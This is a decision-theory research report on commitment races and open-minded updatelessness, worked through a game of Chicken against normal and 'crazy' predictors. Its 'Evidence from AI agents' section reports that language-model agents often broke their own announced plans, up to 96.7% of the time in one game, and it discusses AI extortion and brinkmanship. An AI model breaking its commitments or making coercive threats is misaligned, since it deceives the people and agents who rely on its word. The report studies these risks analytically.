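Let w be the chance that the rival commits to daring while Alice is still thinking. She then has to swerve and gets −1. With probability 1 − w she finishes in time and learns which type she faces. If it is crazy, she plans to swerve and gets −1. If it is normal, she commits to dare and gets 0. The two options are worth:

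- Commit to dare at once: −10p
- Think first: −w − (1 − w)p

Committing at once is better when −10p is greater than −w − (1 − w)p, which simplifies to

p < w / (9 + w).

If w is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. If the rival has only a 10% chance of committing first, the threshold falls to about 1%, and as w approaches 1, it rises to the 10% of the original game. If the rival has no chance of committing first, Alice should think unless she is certain that the predictor is normal.

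Thinking is therefore valuable even in some cases where daring beats swerving. Suppose that p is 8% and w is 0.5. Committing to dare is worth −0.8 and swerving is worth −1, but thinking first is worth −0.54. This calculation favours thinking because it assumes that reflection always reveals the predictor's type. If reflection sometimes fails, the threshold moves up towards 10%.

An agent who has never conceived of crazy predictors does this calculation as though p were zero. She expects 0 from committing at once and −w from thinking first, so she commits if there is any chance that a rival will get ahead of her. She overlooks the crash that her policy might cause, and she sees no benefit in further thought because she thinks there is nothing left to find out. Suppose that w is 0.5 and that she would have given crazy predictors a probability of 20% if she had thought of them. Committing to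 dare is then worth −2 and thinking first is worth −0.6, but she still expects 0 from committing.

A catch-all hypothesis might make her hesitate to commit. If she commits anyway, and thinks of the crazy predictor only when she sees it dare, she has to decide whether her commitment still applies.

### What the pressure requires

Alice gains from her commitment only because the normal predictor reads her policy perfectly. Suppose instead that a normal predictor fails to notice her commitment with probability m, and dares because it expects her to swerve. For Alice, this is as bad as facing a crazy predictor, since both lead to a crash. Even if no predictor is crazy, daring is worth −10m, and she should commit only if m is below 10%. An agent therefore has much less reason to commit early if its rivals can predict it only roughly.

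The rival must also believe that Alice will carry out her policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. It describes the ability to make such commitments as dual-use, because that ability supports treaties and contracts but also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

A commitment's visibility may matter more than whether it is perfectly binding. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models players who can commit to cooperating by adopting a visibly labelled "moral AI", which benefits them when enough other people are willing to cooperate in return. As such people become rarer, players stop adopting the AI. They stop sooner if opponents sometimes fail to see the commitment, but later if the user has a small chance of bypassing it, since the commitment remains visible and credible enough.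 The model covers commitments to cooperate, not threats, so it only suggests what would happen in Chicken.

Agents could avoid some clashes by making their commitments conditional on each other's. For example, each could promise to cooperate provided the other has made the same promise. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that such schemes require agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. Conditional commitments also depend on timing. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, bringing their combined claims to 120%.

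Finally, a commitment helps only if the opponent responds to it. Against a crazy predictor, Alice's resolve only turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that sensible agents would refuse to reward commitments made to exploit them. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, however early it is made, so the person making it would do better to ask for an even split.

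Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well. But someone who turns down $4 because the demand was unfair is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and he was not confident that the AIs people actually build would behave like that.

A 2023 essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, raises a different doubt. A policy of resisting unfair demands prevents conflict if almost everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair, or if opponents choose their demands in response to it. The second condition is hard to count on. The resisting agent has decided not to let its policy depend on the opponent's demand, to avoid being exploited. Its opponent may have reasoned similarly and decided to demand more than half regardless of the agent's policy. A shared decision theory doesn't guarantee agreement either,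 since two agents could still model the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other.

The essay says that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more kinds of agent will accept them. It does not predict that aggressive demands will be the norm. But it argues against being confident that smart agents will always avoid catastrophic conflict, because an AI might become powerful enough to enter a high-stakes negotiation long before it is good at negotiating.

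### Can updateless agents collide?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that going updateless does not get agents out of a commitment race and can make the race worse. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about an opponent can make the best response and avoid a crash, but it also gives the opponent a way to influence its action. An agent that ignores this information keeps its bargaining power but may crash. Soto thinks every agent has to make this trade-off for each piece of information, including what it could work out just by reflecting on the opponent's incentives.

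He imagines a player who has only vague opinions about her opponent. She realizes that further thought might give her a reason to back down, which the opponent could exploit. She currently thinks the opponent will probably yield, so she commits to aggression straight away. If every player reasons this way, they all commit to aggression and end up in the conflict they each most wanted to avoid.

Suppose that two updateless drivers play Chicken with Alice's payoffs, each gets −0.5 if both swerve, and neither lets her choice depend on the other's. A driver who gives probability q to the other daring expects −10q from daring and −q − 0.5(1 − q) from swerving. Daring is better only if q is below 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. So if each driver starts out at least 95% sure that the other will yield, they will crash, even though each followed the best policy by her own prior. *Responses to apparent rationalist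 confusions about game / decision theory* likewise concludes that two updateless agents who avoid conditioning on each other's demands are back in ordinary simultaneous Chicken, with no guarantee that they share a prior.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the opponent can still influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent was updateless from the start.

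Yudkowsky objected that he did not recognize this picture of updatelessness, in which agents refuse to learn things or are terrified of information. On his view, an updateless agent learns freely and reacts to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant to protect itself from its own later reasoning. The only exception would be if an opponent punished it specifically for having learned something, and the opponent would have to give something up to do so.

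Soto accepted this and said his frightened agent had been something of a caricature. But an updateless agent still has to decide in advance which discoveries should affect which actions, and that decision depends on its prior. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, however much they later learn. Greater intelligence might not help either. As a machine gets better at Go, it can beat humans more easily but not copies of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining with other superintelligences is more like playing against a copy.

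Yudkowsky is right that commitment does not require ignorance. Suppose Alice has a test for the predictor's type that a normal predictor cannot fake. She can then adopt the policy "dare, unless the test shows that the predictor is crazy". A normal predictor still swerves, so she gives up no bargaining power by taking the test. She loses only 1 to a crazy predictor, so the policy is worth −p instead of −10p.

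But she can write this exception into her policy only if she has thought of crazy predictors. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent should react as its past self would have wanted, and a past self that never thought of a possibility had no wishes about it. Soto's point about clashing priors also still holds, because testing the opponent's type won't reconcile two agents that have already committed to incompatible demands.

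Another proposal was that each side should avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed this in April 2025 as something an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily do. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He now claims only that his scheme would keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

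### Evidence from AI agents

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested directly whether AI agents commit too early to get ahead of a rival. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) has the closest title, but it studies language-model agents that settle on one interpretation of a task early and follow it for the rest of the run. It measures how similar the model's internal states are across repeated runs of the same task. These agents have no opponent, so they gain no bargaining power by settling early. At most, the paper helps show whether an agent might stop considering alternatives without competitive pressure.

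There is more evidence on whether AI agents keep their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed groups of five agents in six games of ten rounds each. Each round, the agents planned in private, announced what they would do, and then acted. The rate at which they broke their announcements varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke them 61.9% of the time when one player had to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split the bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive meal.

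An announcement from one of these models is therefore a poor substitute for a discarded steering wheel. But the announcements were free and non-binding, so the results do not show how the same models would behave if they could truly bind themselves. Another finding is closer to Soto's worry. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. As a result, some models earned less than others from the first round, and the gap persisted through all ten.

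Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar their co-player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In a single prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. In Chicken, the similarity scores affected behaviour mostly when they were low. Some models therefore base their choices on what they learn about an opponent, which would give the opponent a reason to commit against them. But the experiment gave the models this information outright, and none had to decide whether to commit before learning more.

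Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, plan to test more directly when current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and when they commit before investigating despite having enough time and a clear reason to investigate. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much findings about today's models will apply to later ones.

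## What should a committed agent do when it discovers a new possibility?

Suppose Alice goes updateless before she has thought of crazy predictors, which dare regardless of her policy. As far as she knows, any predictor will swerve if it foresees that she would dare, so she commits to daring whatever it does. The predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy. She must now decide whether her commitment still applies. Macé and colleagues distinguish closed-minded updateless agents, which keep to their existing plan, from open-minded ones, which reconsider it.

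### Keeping to the original plan

A closed-minded Alice dares, just as she would if she had never become aware of crazy predictors. She is dynamically consistent, but so is a sophisticated updateful agent. Consistency alone is therefore a weak reason to imitate her.

Her main defect is that a new possibility cannot change what she does, however likely or dangerous it is. Suppose she decides she should have expected half of all predictors to be crazy. Always daring would then have been worth −5, and swerving whenever the predictor dares −1, but she dares anyway.

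The name "crazy" may make such opponents sound rarer than they are, since Macé and colleagues also apply it to predictors that dare by mistake or because they misread her. They concede that a crazy predictor may be quite unlikely in this game. They find it more plausible that a bargaining partner has committed to a demand because of a fairness principle the agent has never conceived of. For example, an agent that knows only the Nash bargaining solution might resolve to punish anyone who asks for more than that solution allows, and then meet a partner who sincerely follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A closed-minded agent will punish the partner even after learning why the partner asked for more.

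Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent without instructions, because it may discover that its planned action is impossible. Suppose a beginner at chess plans to castle on her next move. Her opponent then explains that a king may not castle across a square that an enemy piece attacks, and his bishop attacks the square her king would cross, so she can't keep to her plan. Macé and colleagues do not consider this defect very serious, since she could be open-minded only in such cases, or follow whichever legal policy is closest to the one she intended. But the second option requires a definition of "closest". She could put her rook where castling would have put it, or drive off the bishop and castle a move later, and her original plan doesn't specify which of these is closer.

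### Switching to the plan it should have made

Macé and colleagues define the open-minded alternative in two steps. An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one that it now thinks it should have held at time 0 over its present awareness state. This replacement is its reconstructed prior. The agent then satisfies ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU) up to some history if, at every point in that history where its awareness grew, it

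- had open-minded priors, and
- began to follow the best available policy, as judged from the hypothetical time 0 at which it held the reconstructed prior.

A policy is available if it prescribes the actions that the agent has taken so far. Between discoveries, the agent behaves like any other updateless agent, because it reconsiders its plan only when its awareness grows. The definition describes the agent only up to a given history, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will remain open-minded afterwards.

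The restriction to available policies can change what the agent should do. Suppose that Omega asks for its $100 in two instalments of $50, and on tails it pays $1,000 only to agents who would have paid both. No-mega pays $1,000 only to agents who would have refused the first. An agent that has never thought of No-mega sees heads and pays the first instalment. It then thinks of No-mega, and decides that it should have given No-mega a probability of 40%. Its policies compare as follows:

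- Refuse from the start: 0.4 × $1,000 = $400
- Pay both instalments: 0.6 × $450 = $270
- Pay the first and refuse the second: 0.6 × 0.5 × −$50 = −$15

Refusing from the start is the best policy, but it is no longer available because the agent has already paid once. Paying both instalments is better than paying only the first, so an agent that follows EA-OMU pays the second, though it would have paid nothing had it thought of No-mega a minute earlier. It pays because, of the policies consistent with what it has done, this is the one it should have chosen at time 0, not because it has already spent $50.

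### Alice discovers the crazy predictor

In the original game Alice could face two situations, one in which the predictor has swerved and one in which it has dared. Once awareness can grow, her history must also record which possibilities she has thought of. Macé and colleagues therefore give her three histories:

- **h1:** she has seen the predictor swerve and is aware only of normal predictors.
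- **h2:** she has seen the predictor dare and is aware only of normal predictors.
- **h3:** she has seen the predictor dare and is aware of both normal and crazy predictors.

They assume that seeing a predictor dare always makes her think of crazy predictors. She therefore never reaches h2, the situation she expects, before the game begins, to be in if the predictor dares.

Three letters describe a policy by giving Alice's actions at h1, h2 and h3 in order, with d for daring and s for swerving. Her original plan covers only h1 and h2, and daring at both is best by her initial prior. Closed-mindedness treats h3 as though it were h2, which gives the policy ddd. The alternative is dds, on which she swerves once she has thought of crazy predictors.

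The normal predictor is fully aware from the start and foresees all three letters. If it foresees ddd, it swerves to avoid a crash. Alice then dares at h1, gets 0, and never thinks of crazy predictors. If it foresees dds, it dares, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, and she gets −1. The crazy predictor dares in either case. If p is the probability that Alice's reconstructed prior gives to a crazy predictor, her two ways of continuing compare as follows:

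| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddd | It swerves: 0 | Crash: −10 | −10p |
| dds | It dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is above 1/10, dds is the unique EA-OMU policy, and if p is below 1/10, ddd is. The threshold is the same as for an Alice who had known about both types from the start, because the reconstructed prior is meant to put her in that position. The policy is unique only among these two continuations of her original plan. A policy such as dss would also have been worth −1, since her choice at h2 never affects the payoff. When p is above 1/10, EA-OMU requires her to swerve at h3.

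Open-minded Alice can therefore differ from both closed-minded and updateful agents. At h3, the three would act as follows:

| Agent | p below 1/10 | p above 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | dare | dare |
| EA-OMU | dare | swerve |
| Updateful | swerve | swerve |

EA-OMU sometimes requires Alice to dare, and these cases are uncomfortable. As in the original game, a normal predictor never dares against someone who really would dare in reply. So if Alice reaches h3 and dares, the predictor must be crazy and she is certain to crash. The predictor could be of either type only if she is going to swerve.

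If Alice dares at h3, she is in the same position as someone who pays Omega after seeing heads. Open-mindedness changes the prior she uses to judge such a sacrifice, but she must still be willing to make one.

The example also makes closed-mindedness look worse than it would in many other cases. When Alice made her plan, she was certain that a predictor who foresaw it would swerve. Her old model therefore ruled out seeing it dare, so she needs a new one whether or not she is open-minded. By contrast, an agent that thinks of No-mega after Omega's coin lands heads has seen nothing surprising, since heads had a probability of one half. Open-mindedness still requires it to reconsider its plan, so the case for reconsidering can't rest only on the old model having failed.

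### Games with more than one tree

An ordinary game tree shows every sequence of moves that the players could make. The usual theory assumes that each player understands the whole tree, but Alice doesn't. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) replaces the single tree with a set of trees, called a generalized extensive-form game. Macé and colleagues use this kind of game for their version of Chicken.

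When the players' only misconception is unawareness, the largest tree shows everything that can really happen. Each smaller tree leaves out some paths and shows the game as it looks to someone who hasn't thought of them. Whenever a player has to move, the model specifies her information set, which is the set of positions she considers possible. In an ordinary game, this set always includes her real position, but in a generalized game it may lie entirely within a smaller tree.

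Alice's game needs two trees. In the larger tree, chance first selects a normal or a crazy predictor, while the smaller tree contains only the normal one. When a normal predictor swerves, Alice's real position is in the larger tree, but she believes she is at h1 in the smaller one. When either type dares, her information set moves to the larger tree. This set, h3, contains two positions, one for each type of predictor. The history h2 exists only in the smaller tree.

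One of Heifetz and colleagues' conditions on information sets is that a player cannot foresee a view of the game that she cannot yet imagine. While Alice sees only the smaller tree, she expects that to continue, so she expects to be at h2 if the predictor dares. In games of pure unawareness with perfect recall, awareness never decreases during play. This is an idealization, since by Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition, a chess player in time trouble can become unaware of a rule she knows.

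In an ordinary game, a strategy can be a complete plan made in advance. For these games, Heifetz and colleagues treat a strategy as a list of what a player would do if she considered each given set of positions possible. She may be unable to write out this list beforehand. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, explain that she may conceive of only some partial strategies at the start, and of more as her awareness grows.

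Alice therefore could not have committed to ddd or dds at time 0. She could commit only to the two letters she understood, or to a general rule for dealing with surprises. The normal predictor can predict the third letter from her character before she knows there is one.

Heifetz and colleagues show with an example that using one large tree and having Alice give crazy predictors a probability of zero can lead to different behaviour, though it may seem simpler. In the example, a decision-maker must choose between two policies, one suited to normal conditions and the other to unusual conditions. An expert who knows the conditions recommends one. The expert shares the decision-maker's interest in making the right choice and would also lose a lot by lying. The expert recommends the policy for unusual conditions.

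If the decision-maker had considered unusual conditions but given them a probability of zero, he would look for the best explanation of the expert's advice, conclude that conditions are unusual after all, and follow the advice. If he has never conceived of unusual conditions, he can only conclude that the expert has irrationally lied, even though lying lowers the expert's own payoff, and he ignores the advice. The surprise might also lead him to imagine something false, such as conditions in which the expert's interests are opposed to his, and he would then ignore the advice for that reason instead.

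Alice could go wrong in the same way. As Macé and colleagues note, the predictor's move might instead make her suspect that it had really swerved and her senses had deceived her, in which case daring would look safe. In their example, they assume that the right hypothesis occurs to her. Foo and Schipper make a similar assumption for their theorem, requiring that the positions a player considers possible include her real one or its counterpart in the tree she has in mind. Without this requirement, a player whose view of the game is too narrow to explain how she reached her position might make up past events. An actual agent has no such guarantee, and EA-OMU can only select the best policy for the possibilities the agent has thought of.

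Another proposal combines the trees into one by adding an initial chance move that selects which tree is real. Heifetz and colleagues explain why this does not produce an ordinary game. Alice would begin certain that the smaller tree was real and later become certain of the larger one, possibly without seeing anything that ruled out the smaller one. Bayes' rule cannot produce this change from a single initial prior. The time 0 perspective in EA-OMU must therefore be hypothetical, because no prior Alice actually held at time 0 covered both trees.

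### Revising the prior without updating on the evidence

Alice becomes aware of crazy predictors by seeing a predictor dare, so she gains a new possibility and new evidence at the same time. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) treats such an event as two successive changes. The agent first becomes aware of a proposition, which changes what it can have beliefs about. It then learns that the proposition is true and conditionalizes on it as usual. EA-OMU changes the prior to account for the new awareness but does not conditionalize on the new evidence.

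Suppose Alice thinks that at time 0 she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%. Under EA-OMU, she uses this 5% to compare ddd with dds, and she dares. An updateful agent would also condition on the predictor's move, and would swerve.

If Alice uses a probability that already reflects the predictor's move, she loses the benefit of being updateless. When she follows ddd, only a crazy predictor ever dares, so seeing a dare raises her probability that the predictor is crazy from 5% to 100%. If she mistook this 100% for her reconstructed prior, she would always swerve at h3, and a normal predictor would foresee it. She therefore has to ask how likely a crazy predictor seemed before the predictor moved, even though the move is the only reason she is asking.

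The two changes can be hard to separate, because becoming aware of something can itself be evidence. Halpern and Piermont give the example of someone who is fairly sure he has thought of everything relevant. He sees another person act strangely and concludes that she is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had overlooked. Even if he doesn't yet see how it explains her behaviour, he now knows that he understood the situation less well than he thought, so he considers it more likely that she has a good reason.

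Alice might learn a similar lesson about her own list of predictors. The definition of open-minded priors doesn't clearly determine whether that lesson belongs in her reconstructed prior. She learned it after time 0, which is a reason to leave it out. But the definition concerns what she should have believed by her current lights, and she now thinks she should have been less sure that her list was complete. Halpern and Piermont have a rule for such cases, but it assumes that the agent had given some probability to having missed something. If the agent had given this zero probability, as Alice seems to have done, they place no constraints on its new beliefs.

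### Is the more-aware prior the right standard?

The case for EA-OMU starts from the ex ante argument for updatelessness. If an agent should follow the best policy as judged from time 0, and it now accepts that its old prior left out something important, it should judge from time 0 using a prior that corrects the omission. Macé and colleagues argue that if Alice endorses her new prior and finds ex ante suboptimal policies unacceptable, she has to accept what EA-OMU recommends.

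A closed-minded agent can accept the ex ante argument and still reject this conclusion. The original prior and the reconstructed one can favour different policies, as they can for the agent that discovers No-mega, and an instruction to do what is best from time 0 doesn't determine which prior to use.

The reconstructed prior is preferable because it covers everything the old one covered and more. Suppose Alice had considered crazy predictors at time 0 and given them a probability of 1%. Her plan would have taken account of them, and anyone who wanted her to change it would have to show that her judgement was wrong. In fact, she had never thought of them, so she made no such judgement. An agent that recognizes its own limits could also decide in advance to defer to a later self that has thought of more possibilities.

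An updateful critic will reply that a later self also has more evidence, and ask why an updateless agent does not defer to that too. Deferring to evidence leads to a loss that is foreseeable at time 0. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent forfeits the prize on tails. Judged by the reconstructed prior, an agent that revises its plan when its awareness grows suffers no such loss overall, because it chooses the available policy with the highest expected utility.

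But this answer also assumes that the reconstructed prior is the one that counts. By her original prior, Alice does worse if a normal predictor can make her swerve, and someone who thinks commitments should be irrevocable will object that she has given up something valuable. This is true against a normal predictor, since she gets −1 instead of 0 and is open to exploitation. But against a crazy predictor she gets −1 instead of −10, so open-mindedness is worth the loss if crazy predictors are common enough.

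Alice may discover crazy predictors and still misjudge how common they are. Suppose that 1% of predictors are crazy, but she decides that her prior should have given them 50%. She follows dds and gets −1 on average, while a closed-minded Alice would get −0.1. If 30% of predictors are crazy, the open-minded Alice still gets −1, but the closed-minded one gets −3. Adding a possibility to the prior improves her decisions only if she also gives it a reasonable probability. In this game, at least, swerving when she should have dared lowers her average payoff by at most 1, while daring when she should have swerved can lower it by as much as 9.

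An agent might also accept the more-aware standard today and still want to stop applying it. Macé and colleagues think that an EA-OMU agent would want to make itself closed-minded only if at least one of three things were true:

- Remaining open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that open-mindedness could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.
- Others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently even when all else is equal, for example because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

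The last of these would violate Policy Fairness, the assumption in Demski and colleagues' tiling theorems that only an agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. Such a violation is also quite plausible in a commitment race. A rival can predict a closed-minded Alice from her plan alone, but to predict an open-minded Alice it must also work out which possibilities might occur to her and what probabilities she would then think she should have given them.

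## Can an opponent gain by making the agent aware of something?

People often recommend updatelessness because it makes an agent hard to exploit, as when Alice's commitment to daring makes a normal predictor swerve. Open-mindedness weakens this protection, because an opponent who knows that a discovery would change Alice's plan may lead her to that discovery.

### How a normal predictor exploits Alice

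Suppose again that Alice thinks of crazy predictors only when she sees the predictor dare, and then decides that she should have given them a probability of 20% at time 0. Under EA-OMU, she therefore follows dds and swerves at h3. A normal predictor that foresees this dares in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1, whereas following ddd would have given her 0.

Macé and colleagues call this weakness awareness-growth exploitability. An agent has it if her method of choosing policies allows the following for some prior and some type of adversary:

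1. The adversary's best policy increases her awareness.
2. Against that type of adversary, the policy she considers best after the discovery gives her strictly less expected utility than the policy she considered best before it, judging both from her new awareness state.

Alice chooses dds because, averaged over both types of predictor, it is worth −1 and ddd is worth −2. Condition 2 concerns only her games against a normal predictor, where dds is worth −1 and ddd is worth 0. So she can be exploitable even though her choice is the best on average.

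At h3, she can't tell whether the predictor is exploiting her. Both types dare against dds, so seeing the predictor dare gives her no evidence about its type. She estimates an 80% chance that she is giving way to a normal predictor, which would have swerved for someone more stubborn.

If Alice had settled on 5% instead of 20%, she would dare at h3, and a normal predictor would gain nothing by making her aware. EA-OMU still counts as exploitable because following it would lead her to swerve under other priors.

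### Why Alice cannot always be both optimal and unexploitable

Macé and colleagues show that, when awareness can grow, no method of choosing policies can guarantee both ex ante optimality and unexploitability. In Alice's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. If her reconstructed prior gives crazy predictors more than 10%, the best available policy has her swerve at h3.
2. If she would swerve at h3, a normal predictor gains by daring and making her aware, so she is exploitable.
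3. If she would dare at h3, no normal predictor gains this way, but her policy is not the best one by her reconstructed prior.
4. At h3, she must either swerve or dare.

The same conflict can arise wherever an adversary can make the agent aware of a fact that changes her mind in the adversary's favour. Her new choice must hurt her in the worlds where the adversary prompts it, but still be the best choice across all the worlds she considers possible. Many discoveries aren't like this. For example, when the agent facing Omega thinks of No-mega, no opponent has prompted her in order to profit from it.

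The conflict also depends on Alice being unable to tell the two types apart at h3, so it would disappear if she had a test that a normal predictor could not fake.

Macé and colleagues consider only policies that fix a definite action for each history, as premise 4 assumes. A calculation original to this report suggests this restriction matters. Suppose Alice uses a random device, whose result nobody can foresee, to dare at h3 with 11% probability, and the predictor's payoffs mirror hers. A normal predictor would expect −10 × 0.11 = −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so it swerves and she gets 0. Against a crazy predictor, her expected payoff is (0.11 × −10) + (0.89 × −1) = −1.99.

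If 20% of predictors are crazy, this policy is worth about −0.4, which is better than either dds or ddd, and a normal predictor cannot exploit it. It resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to refuse an unfair demand just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. But if p is above roughly one half, even this small risk of crashing is too great, so swerving for certain is the best policy and the conflict returns.

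### Refusing to revise when an opponent would profit

An agent could prioritize not being exploitable. Macé and colleagues define unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU), under which the agent follows EA-OMU unless revising her policy would make her exploitable. In that case, she may follow only policies that were acceptable to her before her awareness grew.

UE-OMU is less rigid than closed-mindedness. An agent who thinks of No-mega after Omega's coin lands heads can revise her plan and keep the $100, since no adversary gains by making her think of it. In Chicken, however, ddd is the only unexploitable policy compatible with Alice's original plan, so under UE-OMU she dares at h3 and crashes into every crazy predictor, as she would if she were closed-minded.

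Macé and colleagues reject UE-OMU because it can rule out every policy that the agent considers ex ante optimal. They add that this could happen in practice, since if Alice meets a crazy predictor, she will become aware of crazy predictors and see that her policy is poor. They think UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

An extreme case supports them. Exploitability is defined by how Alice does against a certain type of adversary, regardless of how common that type is. Suppose she concludes that 99% of predictors are crazy. Swerving at h3 is then worth −1 and daring −9.9. UE-OMU still requires her to dare, so that the remaining 1% cannot take advantage of her.

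One could try to fix UE-OMU by having her resist only when exploiters are common enough to justify the crashes. She would then weigh losses to normal predictors against crashes with crazy ones, each by its prior probability, as EA-OMU already does.

### How much does exploitation cost?

How much Alice loses by being exploitable depends on how well her reconstructed prior matches the opponents she meets. The breakdown below, also this report's own calculation, separates her losses to normal predictors from her savings against crazy ones. As before, she gives crazy predictors a probability of 1/2 and follows dds, while the actual fraction of crazy predictors, f, is 1% or 30%. Because she is open-minded, she loses 1 in every game against a normal predictor and saves 9 in every game against a crazy one.

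| Average per game | f = 0.01 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded payoff | −0.1 | −3 |
| Lost to normal predictors by being open-minded | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Saved by not crashing into crazy ones | 0.09 | 2.70 |

When 1% of predictors are crazy, Alice loses eleven times as much to exploitation as she saves by avoiding crashes. When 30% are crazy, normal predictors still exploit her in most of her games, but she averages 2 more per game than she would by daring. Had she known the true probability of a crazy predictor, she would have dared at 1% and swerved at 30%. So exploitation lowers her average payoff only if she puts that probability above the 10% threshold when it is really below.

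The calculation treats f as fixed, but Alice's policy may affect it. In a debate over the proposal, one reader pointed out that a normal opponent who has committed first behaves exactly like a crazy one. If Alice is known to give way when she discovers such opponents, more of her rivals have a reason to commit first. The fraction that would really crash into her then rises, so her willingness to swerve helps create the problem that makes swerving the right response. If she is closed-minded and her rivals know it, they have no such reason to commit.

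### Threats that enlarge the prior

Kokotajlo raised a similar worry with Macé and colleagues. Suppose every agent follows the policy that looks best under its reconstructed prior, and enlarges that prior whenever it discovers a new possibility. An agent can then influence the others by doing something they have never thought of. For example, it might commit to a strange strategy that punishes anyone who doesn't give way. The others see this, add such strategies to their priors, perhaps with high probability, and conclude that they should have planned to give way all along. Agents who expect this to work will hurry to make strange commitments before their rivals do, which restarts the commitment race.

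Macé and colleagues replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about every type from the start. A fully aware Alice who gave crazy predictors a probability of 20% would also have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited her in the same way.

Kokotajlo answered that this could excuse ordinary exploitation as well. If people discover that someone gives in to threats, they threaten her. She may well have wanted to give in if she had known from the beginning that the threat was coming, but this is little comfort to her.

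In response, Macé and colleagues distinguished knowing that an opponent will dare from knowing that it might be crazy. Their fully aware Alice knows only that it might be crazy, and she swerves because she thinks crazy predictors are common enough to be worth avoiding. They asked whether Kokotajlo thought she should never swerve, however likely crazy predictors were. If the probability were 90%, she would lose 9 on average by refusing to swerve, instead of 1 by swerving.

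Open-mindedness is meant to reassure an agent who would otherwise commit early for fear that more thought might weaken her bargaining position. According to Macé and colleagues, it gives opponents a reason to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to be aware of at time 0.

Their reply works if Alice's reconstructed prior is the one she would have held with full awareness, but an opponent may be able to prevent this by leading her to give the new possibility too much weight. For instance, if she treated each type of predictor as equally likely, she would give crazy predictors a probability of 50% as soon as she thought of them, and any predictor that dared could make her swerve.

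An opponent can also choose which possibilities to bring to Alice's attention. Suppose that when Alice thinks of crazy drivers, she gives them a probability of 20% and so swerves. If she had also thought of the licensing test that keeps most of them off the road, she would have given them 5% and still dared. A normal predictor therefore has a reason to make her think of crazy drivers but no reason to mention the test. By the 5% prior, daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so at time 0 she would have wanted to be aware of both crazy drivers and the test, and would have preferred being aware of neither to being aware of crazy drivers alone.

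Kokotajlo's objection is also incomplete, because he did not show how far a threat would change a reconstructed prior. He granted that such a prior may be harder to influence than beliefs that respond to all the evidence. A threat of a kind the agent has already considered gives her no reason to revise her prior. He thought it plausible that open-minded agents would do somewhat better than consequentialists who adapt to every threat, but he wanted to see how much of the problem this solved. Neither side offered a model in which agents choose threats to change each other's priors.

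### Which possibilities do opponents reveal?

Economists have modelled a simpler version of this situation, in which one party decides what to bring to another's attention before they trade. These models show when the first party gains by raising the other's awareness, although neither party is updateless.

An opponent can make the agent aware of something without lying or even giving any information. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a client being told that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement is true whether or not there is a bomb, so it rules nothing out, but a client who had never thought of bombs will now want to plan for one. A rival could likewise tell Alice that some drivers may dare regardless of what she does, and she could not protect herself by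 ignoring everyone who lies.

Staying silent can be just as useful to the builder, because a client who has never thought of bombs will not ask about them or draw any conclusion from the silence. A client who is aware of bombs can ask, and may become suspicious if the builder avoids the question.

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer ordering a good from a supplier. The supplier knows his cost per unit, but the buyer does not, and she has not even conceived of some of the costs he might have. He can first make her aware of some or all of these. She then offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and he accepts one or rejects them all.

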